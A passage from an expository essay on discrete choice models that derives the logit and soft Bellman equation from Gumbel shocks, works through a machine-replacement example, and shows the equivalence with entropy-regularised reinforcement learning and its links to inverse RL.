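| 1 | 1.575 | 0.832 | 2.408 | 3.099 |
| 2 | 1.320 | 2.040 | 3.361 | 4.197 |

**Shifts.** Like every surplus function, the log-sum satisfies L(v + c) = L(v) + c. For the log-sum, this holds because exp(c/σ) factors out of the sum.

**Sensitivity.** If two lists u and v differ by at most Δ in every entry, then L(u) and L(v) differ by at most Δ, as the contraction argument for general shocks implies. For the log-sum, this also follows from the shift property and the fact that L increases with every entry. Together they give L(u) ≤ L(v + Δ) = L(v) + Δ, and the same holds with u and v swapped. L therefore has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the sup norm, which measures the distance between two lists by the largest gap between corresponding entries. This constant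 is the smallest possible, because shifting every entry by Δ changes L by exactly Δ.

**Slope.** Differentiating the logarithm gives

∂L/∂v(a) = σ × (1/σ) exp(v(a)/σ) / Σ exp(v(b)/σ) = π(a).

This is the Williams-Daly-Zachary theorem for Gumbel shocks, derived by calculus rather than by comparing maxima. In the example, raising option 2 from 1 to 1.1 raises the log-sum by 0.0254. The average slope, 0.254, lies between the option's probability before the change (0.245) and after it (0.264).

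### From Thurstone and Luce to McFadden

Economists chose the Gumbel distribution partly because these formulas are convenient and partly for a reason that came from psychology. In 1927 Louis Thurstone proposed that a person judging, for example, which of several tones is loudest experiences each tone as a fixed value plus a random disturbance and picks the tone with the highest total. He assumed the disturbances were normally distributed, but wrote that other distributions might do better.

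R. Duncan Luce took a different approach in 1959 by putting a condition directly on the choice probabilities. Let C be a menu and S a smaller menu taken from it. Luce's choice axiom requires, for every option a in S, that

Pr(a from C) = Pr(a from S) × Pr(choice from C is in S).

The logit example satisfies this condition. If only options 1 and 2 are available, the chance of choosing option 1 is 0.731. When all three options are available, the chance of choosing either 1 or 2 is 0.910. The product, 0.731 × 0.910 = 0.665, is the chance of choosing option 1 from all three.

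When no probability is zero, the axiom holds exactly when there are positive numbers v(a) such that the probability of choosing a from any menu is v(a) divided by the sum of v over that menu. The probabilities from the full menu can serve as these numbers. The ratio of two options' probabilities is therefore the same in every menu that contains both, a property economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives.

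Setting Q(a) = σ log v(a) turns this into the logit formula, but Luce's axiom alone does not connect v to any value that an analyst has measured separately. *An axiomatic foundation of conditional logit* makes a similar point about attributes such as price. The axiom gives a logit model in some unknown, possibly nonlinear function of the attributes, and making that function linear requires a further condition.

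Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, takes the Q-values as given and assumes that the probability ratio π(a)/π(b) is an increasing function ψ of Q(a) − Q(b) alone. With a third option c, π(a)/π(c) is the product of π(a)/π(b) and π(b)/π(c), so ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂) for any gaps d₁ and d₂. The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, which again gives the softmax.

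Luce had noticed that his axiom and Thurstone's normal model gave almost identical predictions for choices between two options. Ernest Adams and Samuel Messick had already shown why in 1957. For pairs, a model with independent disturbances satisfies the axiom exactly when the difference between two disturbances is logistic, with distribution function 1/(1 + exp(−x/σ)). This distribution closely resembles the normal. Luce asked which disturbances have logistic differences, and whether any of them satisfy the axiom for larger menus.

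Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley found that Gumbel disturbances do both. Luce and Patrick Suppes reported their result in 1965, and Yellott's *The Relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (1977) gives a short proof. Each disturbance can be written as −σ log T(a), where the T(a) are independent exponential variables with mean 1. The option with the largest total Q(a) − σ log T(a) is then the one with the smallest T(a)/w(a). These ratios are independent exponential waiting times with rates w(a), so the probability that option a has the smallest ratio is its share of the combined rate, w(a)/W.

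Daniel McFadden made the formula a practical tool for economists in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972), a working paper that he published in 1974. He later recalled in Access Magazine that he drew on Thurstone, Jacob Marschak and Luce. In his version, the value of each option depends on attributes such as cost, and the analyst estimates how much weight people give each attribute. McFadden also proved a converse to Holman and Marley's result. According to *Conditional Logit Models* (2023), a set of lecture notes from the University of Chicago, Luce's axioms lead to the Gumbel distribution if the disturbances meet a technical condition called translation completeness.

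### Yellott's converse, and why it requires three options

Yellott removed that condition. His theorem concerns models in which each option has a fixed value plus a random disturbance, and people choose the option with the highest total. The disturbances are independent and have the same distribution F, and the difference between two of them has a continuous and strictly increasing distribution function. The theorem considers choice probabilities for every menu of two or more options drawn from a set of at least three. Under these assumptions, the model can produce exactly the choice probabilities that satisfy Luce's axiom if and only if F is a Gumbel distribution.

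The theorem would be false if it were restricted to choices between two options. The simplest counterexample is a reversed Gumbel distribution, with its long tail on the left. The difference between two reversed disturbances is still logistic, so the probabilities for any choice between two options stay the same. They change only when there are three or more options.

| Values 2, 1 and 0, σ = 1 | Gumbel shocks | Reversed Gumbel shocks |
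|---|---|---|
| Option 1 against option 2 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Option 1 against option 3 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Option 1 from all three | 0.665 | 0.702 |
| Option 2 from all three | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| Option 3 from all three | 0.090 | 0.053 |

Under the reversed distribution, the odds of choosing option 2 over option 3 are 2.7 to 1 when only those two are available and 4.6 to 1 when option 1 is also available, which violates the axiom. Yellott also cites less obvious distributions that match the Gumbel for pairs. R. G. Laha constructed one in 1964 that is neither a Gumbel nor a reversed Gumbel, and its formula fills at least a page.

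The same lopsidedness explains a puzzle that Luce found in 1959. If people with Gumbel shocks pick the worst option instead of the best, their choices do not follow a logit formula. In the example, they would pick option 3 as the worst 70.2 per cent of the time, whereas a logit with the signs of the values reversed gives 66.5 per cent. Picking the lowest total is the same as changing every sign and picking the highest. But this also reverses the shocks, and because the Gumbel distribution is lopsided, the reversed shocks are no longer Gumbel.

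The converse requires the disturbances to be independent. Adding the same random amount to every option's total changes the distribution of the disturbances but never changes the choice. Yellott concludes that without independence, choice data cannot identify the distribution at all. He had also conjectured that three options would be enough to identify any distribution F, not only the Gumbel, but he gave a counterexample in a later note. The result for the Gumbel still holds, because its proof relies on the fact that the Gumbel's characteristic function, or Fourier transform, is never zero.

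The machine in the running example has only two actions, so the converse does not apply to it. The best total equals the total for replacing, plus the advantage of keeping when that advantage is positive. Its average therefore depends only on the mean shock for replacing and on the distribution of the difference between the shocks. Any mean-zero shocks with a logistic difference would lead to the same choices and the same V. Many applications with more actions also offer the same menu every time, so the data cannot directly test Luce's axiom and the Gumbel distribution is the analyst's assumption.

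### Copies of the same option

Yellott also derived the distribution from a condition weaker than Luce's axiom. Suppose a person choosing between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk is instead offered k identical cups of coffee, k of tea and k glasses of milk. It seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should stay the same. If every cup and glass has its own independent shock with distribution function F(x), the largest shock among the k coffees has distribution function F(x)ᵏ, and the same is true for tea and milk. Yellott proved that the probabilities stay the same for all values and every k only if F(x)ᵏ is a shifted copy of F(x), and that only the Gumbel distribution has this property. For Gumbel shocks the shift is σ log k for every drink, so it cancels. If the shocks had an upper limit, a large enough k would make the person choose the drink with the highest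 value almost every time.

The cancellation fails if the experimenter duplicates only one of the drinks. If the three drinks have equal values, adding a second cup of tea lowers the chance of coffee from 1/3 to 1/4, although the person is offered no new kind of drink. The log-sum also rises, from σ log 3 to σ log 4. Economists call this the red bus and blue bus problem, after a commuter who is offered a second bus that differs only in colour.

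Pitis gives a version in which a language model chooses among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The softmax gives the ten paraphrases a combined probability of 91 per cent and the distinct response 9 per cent. The error comes from treating the paraphrases' shocks as independent. Nested logit models reduce it by letting similar options have correlated shocks.

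### Normal shocks

Normal shocks can have any pattern of correlation, and they are easy to use when there are two options. If the shocks are independent, each with standard deviation τ, the probability of choosing option 1 over option 2 is Φ((Q(1) − Q(2))/(τ√2)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This is the binary probit model, which *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976) traces to Thurstone. With a suitable τ, its probabilities differ from the logit probabilities by less than 0.01, whatever the gap between Q(1) and Q(2).

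With three or more options, the formulas are no longer simple. The largest of several normal variables is not normal, so max-stability cannot simplify the calculation. The probability of each option is an integral with no general closed form, and when the shocks are correlated the integral can have as many as n − 1 dimensions. The expected maximum is also an integral of this kind, and solving a dynamic model requires computing it for every state in every iteration.

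Normal and Gumbel shocks may give similar choice probabilities. For options with values 2, 1 and 0, Gumbel shocks give probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, while independent normal shocks with the same variance give 0.657, 0.261 and 0.082.

Replacing Gumbel shocks with normal shocks of the same variance changes the expected shock among people who choose each option more than it changes the choice probabilities. With two options worth 1 and 0, the probability of choosing the better option is 0.731 with Gumbel shocks and 0.709 with normal shocks. People with Gumbel shocks average a total utility of 1.313 whichever option they choose. With normal shocks, those who choose the better option average 1.438 and those who choose the other average 1.069. If the shocks are normal, an analyst who uses the logit to work out how well off each group is would miss this gap of 0.37.

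Hausman and Wise (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, thought the logit's simplicity did not make up for independence of irrelevant alternatives, which they considered "quite unrealistic in many choice situations". They proposed a way to estimate a model with correlated normal shocks that was feasible on the computers of the time. Correlated shocks allow a new blue bus to take most of its passengers from the red bus and few from cars.

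## The soft Bellman equation and the dynamic logit

Rust's general theorem leaves one piece unspecified: the average, over the shocks, of the best total value in each state. When the shocks are independent Gumbel variables with mean zero and scale σ, that average is the log-sum. The dynamic problem then consists of two equations:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σ p(s'|s,a) V(s')
V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/σ).

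The first sum is over next states, and the second is over the actions available in s. Each equation depends on the other, so a solution must satisfy both.

### Three ways to write it

Putting the first equation into the second eliminates Q:

V(s) = σ log Σ exp( [ r(s,a) + β Σ p(s'|s,a) V(s') ] / σ ).

This is the soft Bellman equation. It differs from the hard one only in that the log-sum replaces the maximum. Putting the second equation into the first eliminates V instead:

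Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σ p(s'|s,a) σ log Σ exp(Q(s',a')/σ).

Machine-learning researchers often prefer this form, because someone who knows Q can choose an action without knowing the transition probabilities.

Rust worked with a third unknown, the expected value of the next state, EV(s,a) = Σ p(s'|s,a) V(s'). It satisfies

EV(s,a) = Σ p(s'|s,a) σ log Σ exp( [ r(s',a') + β EV(s',a') ] / σ ).

This form separates the reward, which the analyst has a formula for, from EV, which a computer has to find. It can also be compact. In the bus model, a new engine starts from zero mileage however old its predecessor was, so EV(s,replace) is the same number in every state. Iskhakov presents this version alongside the hard Bellman equation in a course notebook on the bus model.

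The three forms are equivalent. Averaging V over next states gives EV, adding r to βEV gives Q, and taking the log-sum of Q gives V again. When the last period is known, the equations don't have to be solved simultaneously. Gleave and Toyer start from the final period, where Q is the reward, and work backwards, taking a log-sum at each step. With an infinite horizon, the solution is the set of values that this backward step leaves unchanged.

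### The choice probabilities

The logit formula divides exp(Q(s,a)/σ) by the sum of such terms over all actions. By the definition of V, that sum is exp(V(s)/σ). Hence

π(a|s) = exp( (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / σ ).

This is the dynamic logit. Taking logarithms gives σ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), and Rawat and Rust point out that reinforcement learning calls the right-hand side the advantage of the action. The best action has an advantage of zero in the hard problem, but here every advantage is negative if there are two or more actions. This is because V includes the average benefit of seeing the shocks before choosing, while Q(s,a) leaves out the current shock.

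For two actions such as keeping and replacing, the log odds are

log( π(keep|s)/π(replace|s) ) = [ r(s,keep) − r(s,replace) + β( EV(s,keep) − EV(s,replace) ) ] / σ.

The difference in expected future value depends on the rewards in every state the decision maker might reach.

### Why there is exactly one solution

Rust's general theorem guarantees a single solution, and for the log-sum the proof is short. If two guesses at V differ by at most Δ in any state, the resulting Q-values differ by at most βΔ. The log-sums of two lists differ by no more than the largest difference between corresponding entries, so the updated values also differ by at most βΔ. The soft Bellman update is therefore a contraction with modulus β, and applying it repeatedly converges to the equation's only solution.

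Kang gives the same argument for the Q form. There the log-sum comes before the discounted average instead of after it, but the modulus is still β.

The contraction modulus cannot be smaller than β, because adding a constant c to V in every state adds βc to every Q-value and therefore exactly βc to the updated V. Errors in the overall level of V are the slowest to disappear, but they have no effect on choices.

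### Solving the machine example

Let the operator of the machine have mean-zero Gumbel shocks with σ = 1, and leave the costs and transitions as they were. The values satisfy

V(G) = log( exp(0.9 V(W)) + exp(−3 + 0.9 V(G)) )
V(W) = log( exp(−2 + 0.9 V(W)) + exp(−3 + 0.9 V(G)) ).

Write D for V(G) − V(W). The advantage of keeping over replacing is 3 − 0.9D in G and 1 − 0.9D in W. Factoring the replacement term, which is the same in both states, out of each logarithm and subtracting leaves a single equation:

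D = log( 1 + exp(3 − 0.9D) ) − log( 1 + exp(1 − 0.9D) ).

The soft Bellman equation in this example has no closed-form solution, but repeated substitution converges quickly. The table starts with V = 0 in both states. Each row gives the values after k rounds of substitution and the replacement probabilities they imply.

| k | V(G) | D | Replace in G | Replace in W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.047 | 0.269 |
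| 1 | 0.05 | 1.735 | 0.192 | 0.637 |
| 2 | −1.31 | 1.200 | 0.128 | 0.520 |
| 3 | −2.12 | 1.403 | 0.150 | 0.565 |
| 4 | −3.01 | 1.329 | 0.141 | 0.549 |
| 5 | −3.75 | 1.356 | 0.144 | 0.555 |
| 6 | −4.44 | 1.346 | 0.143 | 0.553 |
| Limit | −10.59 | 1.349 | 0.144 | 0.553 |

Row k describes an operator who has k periods left after the current one. In the last period (k = 0), a good machine has no future use, so the operator replaces a worn one only when the shocks strongly favour it. With one period left, a good machine is worth 1.735 more than a worn one. With two left, the operator can also replace a worn machine next period, and the gap falls to 1.2.

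After six rounds the probabilities are within 0.001 of their limits, but V(G) is still more than 6 away from its limit. Because the slope of log(1 + exp(d)) is the probability of keeping the machine, each round near the solution multiplies the error in D by −0.9 × (0.856 − 0.447), or about −0.37, but multiplies the error in the level of V by 0.9. Rawat and Rust mention methods that take advantage of this by solving for differences in value. They also warn that when β is close to 1, a function can nearly satisfy the Bellman equation and still be far from the solution. If the function is off by a constant C everywhere, the two sides of the equation differ by only (1 − β)C.

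With D = 1.349, the first equation becomes V(G) = −3 + 0.9 V(G) + 1.941, so V(G) = −10.59 and V(W) = −11.94. The Q-values are

Q(G, keep) = 0.9 × (−11.94) = −10.75
Q(G, replace) = −3 + 0.9 × (−10.59) = −12.53
Q(W, keep) = −2 + 0.9 × (−11.94) = −12.75
Q(W, replace) = −3 + 0.9 × (−10.59) = −12.53.

The dynamic logit gives a replacement probability of exp(−1.941) = 0.144 for a good machine and exp(−0.592) = 0.553 for a worn one, whereas the hard rule replaced every worn machine and no good ones. At this noise level the operator keeps worn machines almost half the time, because replacing is better by only 0.21 on average and the shocks have a standard deviation of 1.28.

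### Euler's constant and the location of the shocks

Textbooks disagree about whether Euler's constant belongs in these formulas. Suppose that every shock has mean m instead of zero. The smoothed value becomes

V(s) = m + σ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/σ).

Take the mean-zero solution and add a constant c to V in every state. Each Q-value rises by βc, so the right-hand side rises by m + βc. The equation holds if c = m + βc, which gives c = m/(1 − β). A non-zero mean m shifts V by m/(1 − β), the present value of receiving m in every period, and shifts Q by βm/(1 − β). The shift in Q is the same for all actions, so the choice probabilities stay the same.

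Gumbel shocks with location zero and σ = 1 have mean m = 0.577. In the machine example, they would raise V by 5.77, to −4.82 in G and −6.17 in W. They would also raise every Q by 5.19, so the operator would still replace a worn machine with probability 0.553. If V includes m, the short form of the dynamic logit becomes exp((Q(s,a) − V(s) + m)/σ).

In *Dynamic discrete choice models*, Llull includes γ in V and βγ in the recursion for the choice-specific values, then drops the constant in a footnote because it doesn't affect the choice. Rust avoids the constant by setting the location of each shock to −γ in the 1985 working paper, which makes the mean zero. In the 1987 article, the constant has the opposite sign in the density. This would give the shocks a mean of 2γ, but the log-sum formula that follows is the one for mean zero. The sign error doesn't affect the estimates, because a common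 mean doesn't affect choices.

The constant is harmless only if the mean is the same for every action, in every state and in every period. A higher mean for one action has the same effect as a higher reward for that action, and a higher mean in one state makes people more likely to choose actions that lead to it.

The choice between the two shock conventions matters in models where people can leave for good. Suppose the operator could close the workshop and receive 0 from then on, with no further shocks. With location-zero shocks, the operator would receive an extra 0.577 in every period the workshop stayed open. Switching conventions would then change the predicted closure rate, unless the analyst also adjusted the reward for staying open.

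### Only the ratio of reward to noise matters

In the dynamic model, as in a single period, an analyst cannot estimate σ separately from the rewards. Dividing the Q form of the equation by σ gives

Q(s,a)/σ = r(s,a)/σ + β Σ p(s'|s,a) log Σ exp(Q(s',a')/σ).

This is the soft Bellman equation for a problem with σ = 1 and rewards r/σ. Its unique solution is Q/σ, and the logit formula depends only on Q/σ. An operator who faces costs of 2 and 3 with σ = 1 therefore behaves like one who faces costs of 200 and 300 with σ = 100. V and Q are 100 times as large in the second case, but every replacement probability is the same.

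Researchers usually set σ = 1 and so measure rewards in units of the shock scale. Llull reports a replication of the bus study in which the estimated replacement cost for the full sample, in units of σ, is 9.75, with a standard error of 0.89. If an invoice showed that a replacement costs 4,000 dollars, σ would be about 410 dollars, and multiplying the other estimated costs by σ would convert them to dollars.

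### From no noise to nothing but noise

As σ falls to zero, the soft equation turns into the hard one. Write V₀ for the hard solution and n for the largest number of actions in any state, and let Δ be the largest amount by which the soft V exceeds V₀. The log-sum exceeds the largest Q-value by at most σ log n, and the soft Q-values exceed the hard ones by at most βΔ. So Δ can be at most βΔ + σ log n, which means

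V(s) − V₀(s) ≤ σ log n / (1 − β).

The soft value is also never below the hard one. Because the shocks have mean zero, a decision maker could ignore them, follow the hard rule and get V₀ on average. Responding optimally to the shocks does at least as well. The upper bound holds with equality when every state has n actions and all rewards are zero, since the shocks are then the only payoffs.

In the machine example with σ = 1, the bound is 6.93 and the actual gaps are 3.62 in G and 3.85 in W. The next table gives the solution for other values of σ.

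| σ | V(G) | V(W) | Replace in G | Replace in W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (hard) | −14.21 | −15.79 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | −14.20 | −15.78 | 0.000 | 0.985 |
| 0.5 | −13.13 | −14.61 | 0.034 | 0.660 |
| 1 | −10.59 | −11.94 | 0.144 | 0.553 |
| 2 | −4.43 | −5.65 | 0.278 | 0.512 |
| 10 | 50.10 | 49.05 | 0.449 | 0.499 |

With σ = 10, both values are positive even though no reward is above zero. The operator now mostly picks whichever action has the larger shock, and the larger of two such shocks averages 6.93, which is more than any of the costs.

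At σ = 0.1 the values are within 0.01 of the hard solution, although the bound allows a gap of 0.69. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, explain why such bounds are pessimistic. They study how much ordinary reward, excluding any benefit from the noise itself, a decision maker loses by following the soft policy instead of the optimal one. Earlier results showed that this loss is at most proportional to σ. Müller and Cayci prove that it falls exponentially in 1/σ, at a rate that depends on the problem, and that this rate is the best possible up to slower-changing factors.

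In the machine example, when σ is small, almost the only mistake the soft policy makes is to keep a worn machine. Replacing it is better by 0.42, so the probability of this mistake is about exp(−0.42/σ). Starting from a worn machine, the soft policy loses 0.033 in total at σ = 0.1, but only 0.0005 at σ = 0.05.

If two actions tie in the hard problem, the soft policy still converges as σ goes to zero, but not necessarily to an even split. Suppose a traveller chooses between two roads, each leading to its own final stop, and all rewards are zero. The first stop offers one action and the second offers two, each with its own shock, so the first stop is worth 0 and the second is worth σ log 2. With β = 0.9, the odds of taking the second road are exp(0.9 log 2), or 1.87 to 1, which is a probability of 0.65. Since σ cancels, the probability stays at 0.65 as σ goes to zero.

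Müller and Cayci identify the limit in general as a maximum-entropy policy among the optimal ones, with entropy measured over the whole future and not just in the current choice. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gets the even split instead by calculating the Q-values at one noise level, applying the softmax at a higher one, and letting the ratio of the first level to the second go to zero as both shrink.

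Rawat and Rust write that the policy becomes uniform as σ grows without limit, a common statement that is true when every state offers the same number of actions, as in the machine example. Rewards become negligible relative to σ, and with equal numbers of actions every state has the same prospect of good shocks. But the traveller still takes the second road 65 per cent of the time, however large σ is, because that road leads to more options.

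For any σ above zero, the noise makes V, Q and the likelihood differentiable in the costs. A small increase in the replacement price lowers V(G) by 3.74 times that increase, because 3.74 is the expected discounted number of replacements from G onwards. Rust's nested fixed-point estimator uses this differentiability. An outer search adjusts the costs to increase the likelihood, and for each trial value of the costs, an inner routine, usually Newton's method, solves the soft Bellman equation.

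### Applying a softmax to the hard values

A simpler way to model random choices is to solve the hard Bellman equation and then apply the softmax to its Q-values. Ramachandran and Amir modelled an expert this way in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). They took the probability of an action to be proportional to exp(αQ*(s,a)), where Q* is the hard optimal value and α, which is 1/σ in the notation used here, measures the analyst's confidence in the expert's ability to choose good actions. They then combined this likelihood with a prior over rewards to get a posterior distribution over rewards instead of a single estimate.

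The probabilities of the available actions must add up to 1, so each exponential must be divided by the sum of exp(αQ*) over those actions. Ramachandran and Amir wrongly absorb this sum into a constant when they compare different rewards, even though it depends on the reward. Without this sum, raising the reward by the same amount in every state would make any record of behaviour look more probable, although it would not change any choice.

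*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a softmax of the hard Q-values "Boltzmann-rational" and a softmax of the soft Q-values optimal for maximal causal entropy. Most IRL algorithms assume one of these two policies or perfectly optimal behaviour. *Inverse reinforcement learning for autonomous navigation via differentiable semantic mapping and planning* (2021) attributes the difference to how each model values the next state. The Boltzmann model assumes that the agent will take the best action there, while the soft model assumes that it will keep following its current policy. The 2021 paper describes the Boltzmann policy as new to IRL, but Ramachandran and Amir had already used it in 2007.

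In the machine example with σ = 1, the softmax of the hard Q-values gives replacement probabilities of 0.171 in G and 0.604 in W, compared with 0.144 and 0.553 in the Rust model. An operator who ignores future shocks therefore replaces too often, as with the uniform shocks. The chosen action's average shock is 0.69 in W, where the two actions are close in value, and 0.41 in G, so future shocks partly offset the disadvantage of a worn machine.

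An operator who overlooks future shocks makes two errors. He fails to foresee that his choices will vary, and he fails to count the benefit of that variation. To separate the two, suppose he knows that his future choices will be random but gains nothing from it, as if he sometimes chose the wrong action by accident. The value of a state is then the average Q-value of the chosen action, with no shock added. Solving the example again gives probabilities of 0.163 and 0.590. Nearly three quarters of the difference between the two models comes from the benefit of future shocks, and the rest comes from foreseeing the variation.

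Fitting the wrong model distorts the estimated replacement price. Suppose the operator follows the Rust model, but an analyst fits a softmax of hard Q-values with σ = 1 to the observed choice frequencies. The analyst correctly estimates the cost of keeping a worn machine as 2, because in both models this cost equals the difference between the log odds in the two states. In the hard problem, keeping a good machine is better than replacing it by R/1.9, where R is the replacement price. The analyst equates this with the observed log odds of 1.786 and concludes that R is 3.39, when the true price is 3.

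The analyst's model would still fit perfectly, since two costs are enough to match two frequencies. A price change would hardly reveal the error either. If the price rises by 1, the Rust model predicts that the operator will replace 36.7 per cent of worn machines, and the analyst's model predicts 35.6 per cent.

The models would be much easier to tell apart when the choices lead to different numbers of later options. For the traveller, the two roads have equal hard Q-values, so a softmax over those values predicts an even split, while the Rust model predicts odds of 1.87 to 1. If the second road led to ten options instead of two, the Rust model would predict odds of 7.9 to 1, and the softmax over hard Q-values would still predict an even split. The Rust prediction is reasonable if the ten options differ in ways that the traveller will discover on arrival. If they are near-copies, like the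 red and blue buses, the assumption of independent shocks exaggerates the value of the second road, and this error affects choices made long before the traveller reaches that road.

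## Entropy as a second route to the same equation: soft Q-learning

Now remove the shocks. The operator sees whether the machine is good or worn, and nothing else affects the payoff. Instead of picking an action, the operator sets a probability for each action and lets chance decide. Each period pays the reward for the action that comes up plus σ times the entropy of the probabilities. The operator wants the policy that maximises

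V_π(s) = E[ Σ βᵗ ( r(sₜ,aₜ) + σ H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ], with s₀ = s.

Machine-learning researchers call this entropy-regularised or maximum-entropy control. With σ = 0 it is the ordinary Markov decision problem, in which randomising gains nothing. With σ > 0, the best policy gives every action some probability, because the entropy gained per unit of probability moved to an unused action keeps growing as the amount moved shrinks. Moving a probability of 0.01 to such an action raises the entropy by 0.056, or 5.6 per unit, while moving 0.0001 raises it by about 10 per unit.

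### The one-period identity

Suppose there is one period and action a has value v(a). The problem is to choose probabilities π(a) that maximise Σ π(a) v(a) + σ H(π). Write L for the log-sum σ log Σ exp(v(a)/σ), and π* for the softmax probabilities, π*(a) = exp((v(a) − L)/σ). Taking logarithms gives v(a) = L + σ log π*(a), and substituting this into the objective gives

Σ π(a) v(a) + σ H(π) = L − σ Σ π(a) log( π(a)/π*(a) ).

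The last sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of π from π*, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is never negative. Since log x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1,

Σ π(a) log( π*(a)/π(a) ) ≤ Σ π(a) ( π*(a)/π(a) − 1 ) ≤ 0,

where the sums run over actions with π(a) > 0. The objective is therefore at most L, and it equals L only when π is the softmax.

*Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) uses this argument with integrals in place of sums. Kang instead uses a Lagrange multiplier, which gives the condition that v(a) − σ log π(a) must be the same for every action. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) calls the identity the Gibbs variational principle.

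The KL version also shows exactly how far the objective falls below its maximum under any other choice probabilities. For values 2, 1 and 0 with σ = 1, the maximum is 2.408. Always taking the first option gives a value of 2 and no entropy, which is 0.408 below the maximum. Choosing evenly among the three gives an average value of 1 plus entropy of log 3, for a total of 2.099, which is 0.309 below the maximum.

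### From one period to many

In the dynamic problem, define Q(s,a) as before, as the reward now plus the discounted value of the next state. Q leaves out the current period's entropy, just as it left out the current shock in the Rust model. The best probabilities in state s then solve the one-period problem with v(a) = Q(s,a), so

V(s) = max over π(·|s) of { Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a) + σ H(π(·|s)) } = σ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/σ).

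This is the soft Bellman equation, and the maximising policy is the dynamic logit.

It remains to check that no other plan does better. Let V solve the soft Bellman equation, and let KL(s) be the divergence of some policy π from the softmax in state s. The one-period identity gives

V(s) = Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a) + σ H(π(·|s)) + σ KL(s).

Q contains the V of the next state, and the same identity applies there. Repeating the substitution k times leaves a remainder that shrinks like βᵏ, so in the limit

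V(s) = V_π(s) + σ E[ Σ βᵗ KL(sₜ) ].

Every policy's value falls short of V by the policy's discounted divergence from the softmax. For example, the hard rule keeps the machine when it is good (G) and replaces it when it is worn (W). With σ = 1, the rule's divergence is −log 0.856 = 0.155 in G and −log 0.553 = 0.592 in W. Starting from G, the machine spends 5.26 discounted periods in G and 4.74 in W under this rule. The total shortfall is therefore 5.26 × 0.155 + 4.74 × 0.592 = 3.62, which equals the gap between the soft value of −10.59 and the hard value of −14.21.

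The agent also plans for future entropy. The traveller who chose between two roads prefers the second because it leads to a stop where the traveller can still randomise over more than one option.

### The equivalence theorem

Kang proves the equivalence for σ = 1, and dividing all the rewards by σ extends it to any positive scale. It compares a Rust model with an entropy-regularised agent under these conditions:

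- Both have the same states, actions, initial distribution, reward r, transition probabilities p and discount factor β.
- The shocks in the Rust model are Gumbel variables with mean zero and scale σ, independent across actions and periods.
- The weight on entropy equals the shock scale σ.

Then Q, V and π are the same in both models, and so is the probability of every sequence of observed states and actions.

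V solves the soft Bellman equation in the Rust model because the log-sum is the expected maximum of value plus shock, and it does so for the entropy-regularised agent because the log-sum is also the maximum of expected value plus entropy. The equation has only one solution, so the two V's are equal. V determines Q through r, p and β, and Q determines π through the softmax. The probability of a sequence of observations is the product of the initial, choice and transition probabilities, all of which are the same in both models.

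A non-zero mean would again change only the level of V and Q, but the condition on the entropy weight matters for behaviour. With costs of 2 and 3, an operator with shocks of scale 1 replaces 55 per cent of worn machines, while an agent with an entropy weight of 0.5 replaces 66 per cent.

*Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space* (Zeng, Hong and Garcia, 2024) states the same equivalence for zero-mean Gumbel shocks with variance π²/6 (the σ = 1 case). *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2026) traces the equivalence to a 2015 paper by Stefano Ermon and colleagues. Fitting either model to the same data under the same restrictions gives the same inferred rewards.

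The models still describe different agents. For a worn machine with σ = 1, they compare as follows.

| | Rust model | Entropy-regularised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Information before acting | State and shocks | State only |
| Choice, given that information | Deterministic | Random |
| Extra payoff after keeping | A shock averaging 0.81 | 0.69 for certain |
| Extra payoff after replacing | A shock averaging 0.59 | 0.69 for certain |

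The extra payoffs agree only after averaging over the two actions. Learning algorithms often replace the entropy with −σ log π(a|s) for the action the agent took. This gives 0.81 for keeping and 0.59 for replacing, which matches the average shock for each action and leaves the expected total unchanged.

### Why the entropy equals the average shock

Direct calculation in the section on the Gumbel distribution showed that the chosen action's shock averages σH(π). A second argument explains why maximising over probabilities and responding to shocks are the same problem.

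Take any rule for responding to mean-zero Gumbel shocks, sensible or not, and let π be the choice probabilities it produces. Suppose for the moment that each action has the artificial value v(a) = σ log π(a). No rule can earn more on average than the expected maximum of value plus shock, which is

σ log Σ exp(v(a)/σ) = σ log Σ π(a) = 0.

Hence Σ π(a) σ log π(a) + (average shock of the chosen action) ≤ 0, which rearranges to

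average shock of the chosen action ≤ σ H(π).

The average shock depends only on the rule, so the artificial values can now be dropped. The bound is attainable, because a decision maker who picks the action with the largest σ log π(a) + ε(a) chooses with probabilities π and gets an average shock of exactly σH(π).

We can therefore divide the Rust operator's problem into two steps. The operator first chooses how often to take each action in each state, then matches actions to shocks to maximise the expected shock value at those frequencies. The second step is worth σH(π) for any frequencies π. Substituting this value into the first step gives the entropy-regularised problem, so the two models share an objective as well as a solution.

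This depends on the operator using the shocks well. Suppose the Rust operator ignored them and chose at random, replacing worn machines with probability 55.3 per cent. The choice frequencies and their entropy would not change, but the average shock to the chosen action would be zero.

### Splitting a value into two parts

For the optimal policy, V divides into discounted rewards and discounted shocks:

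V_r(s) = Σ π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + β Σ p(s'|s,a) V_r(s') ]
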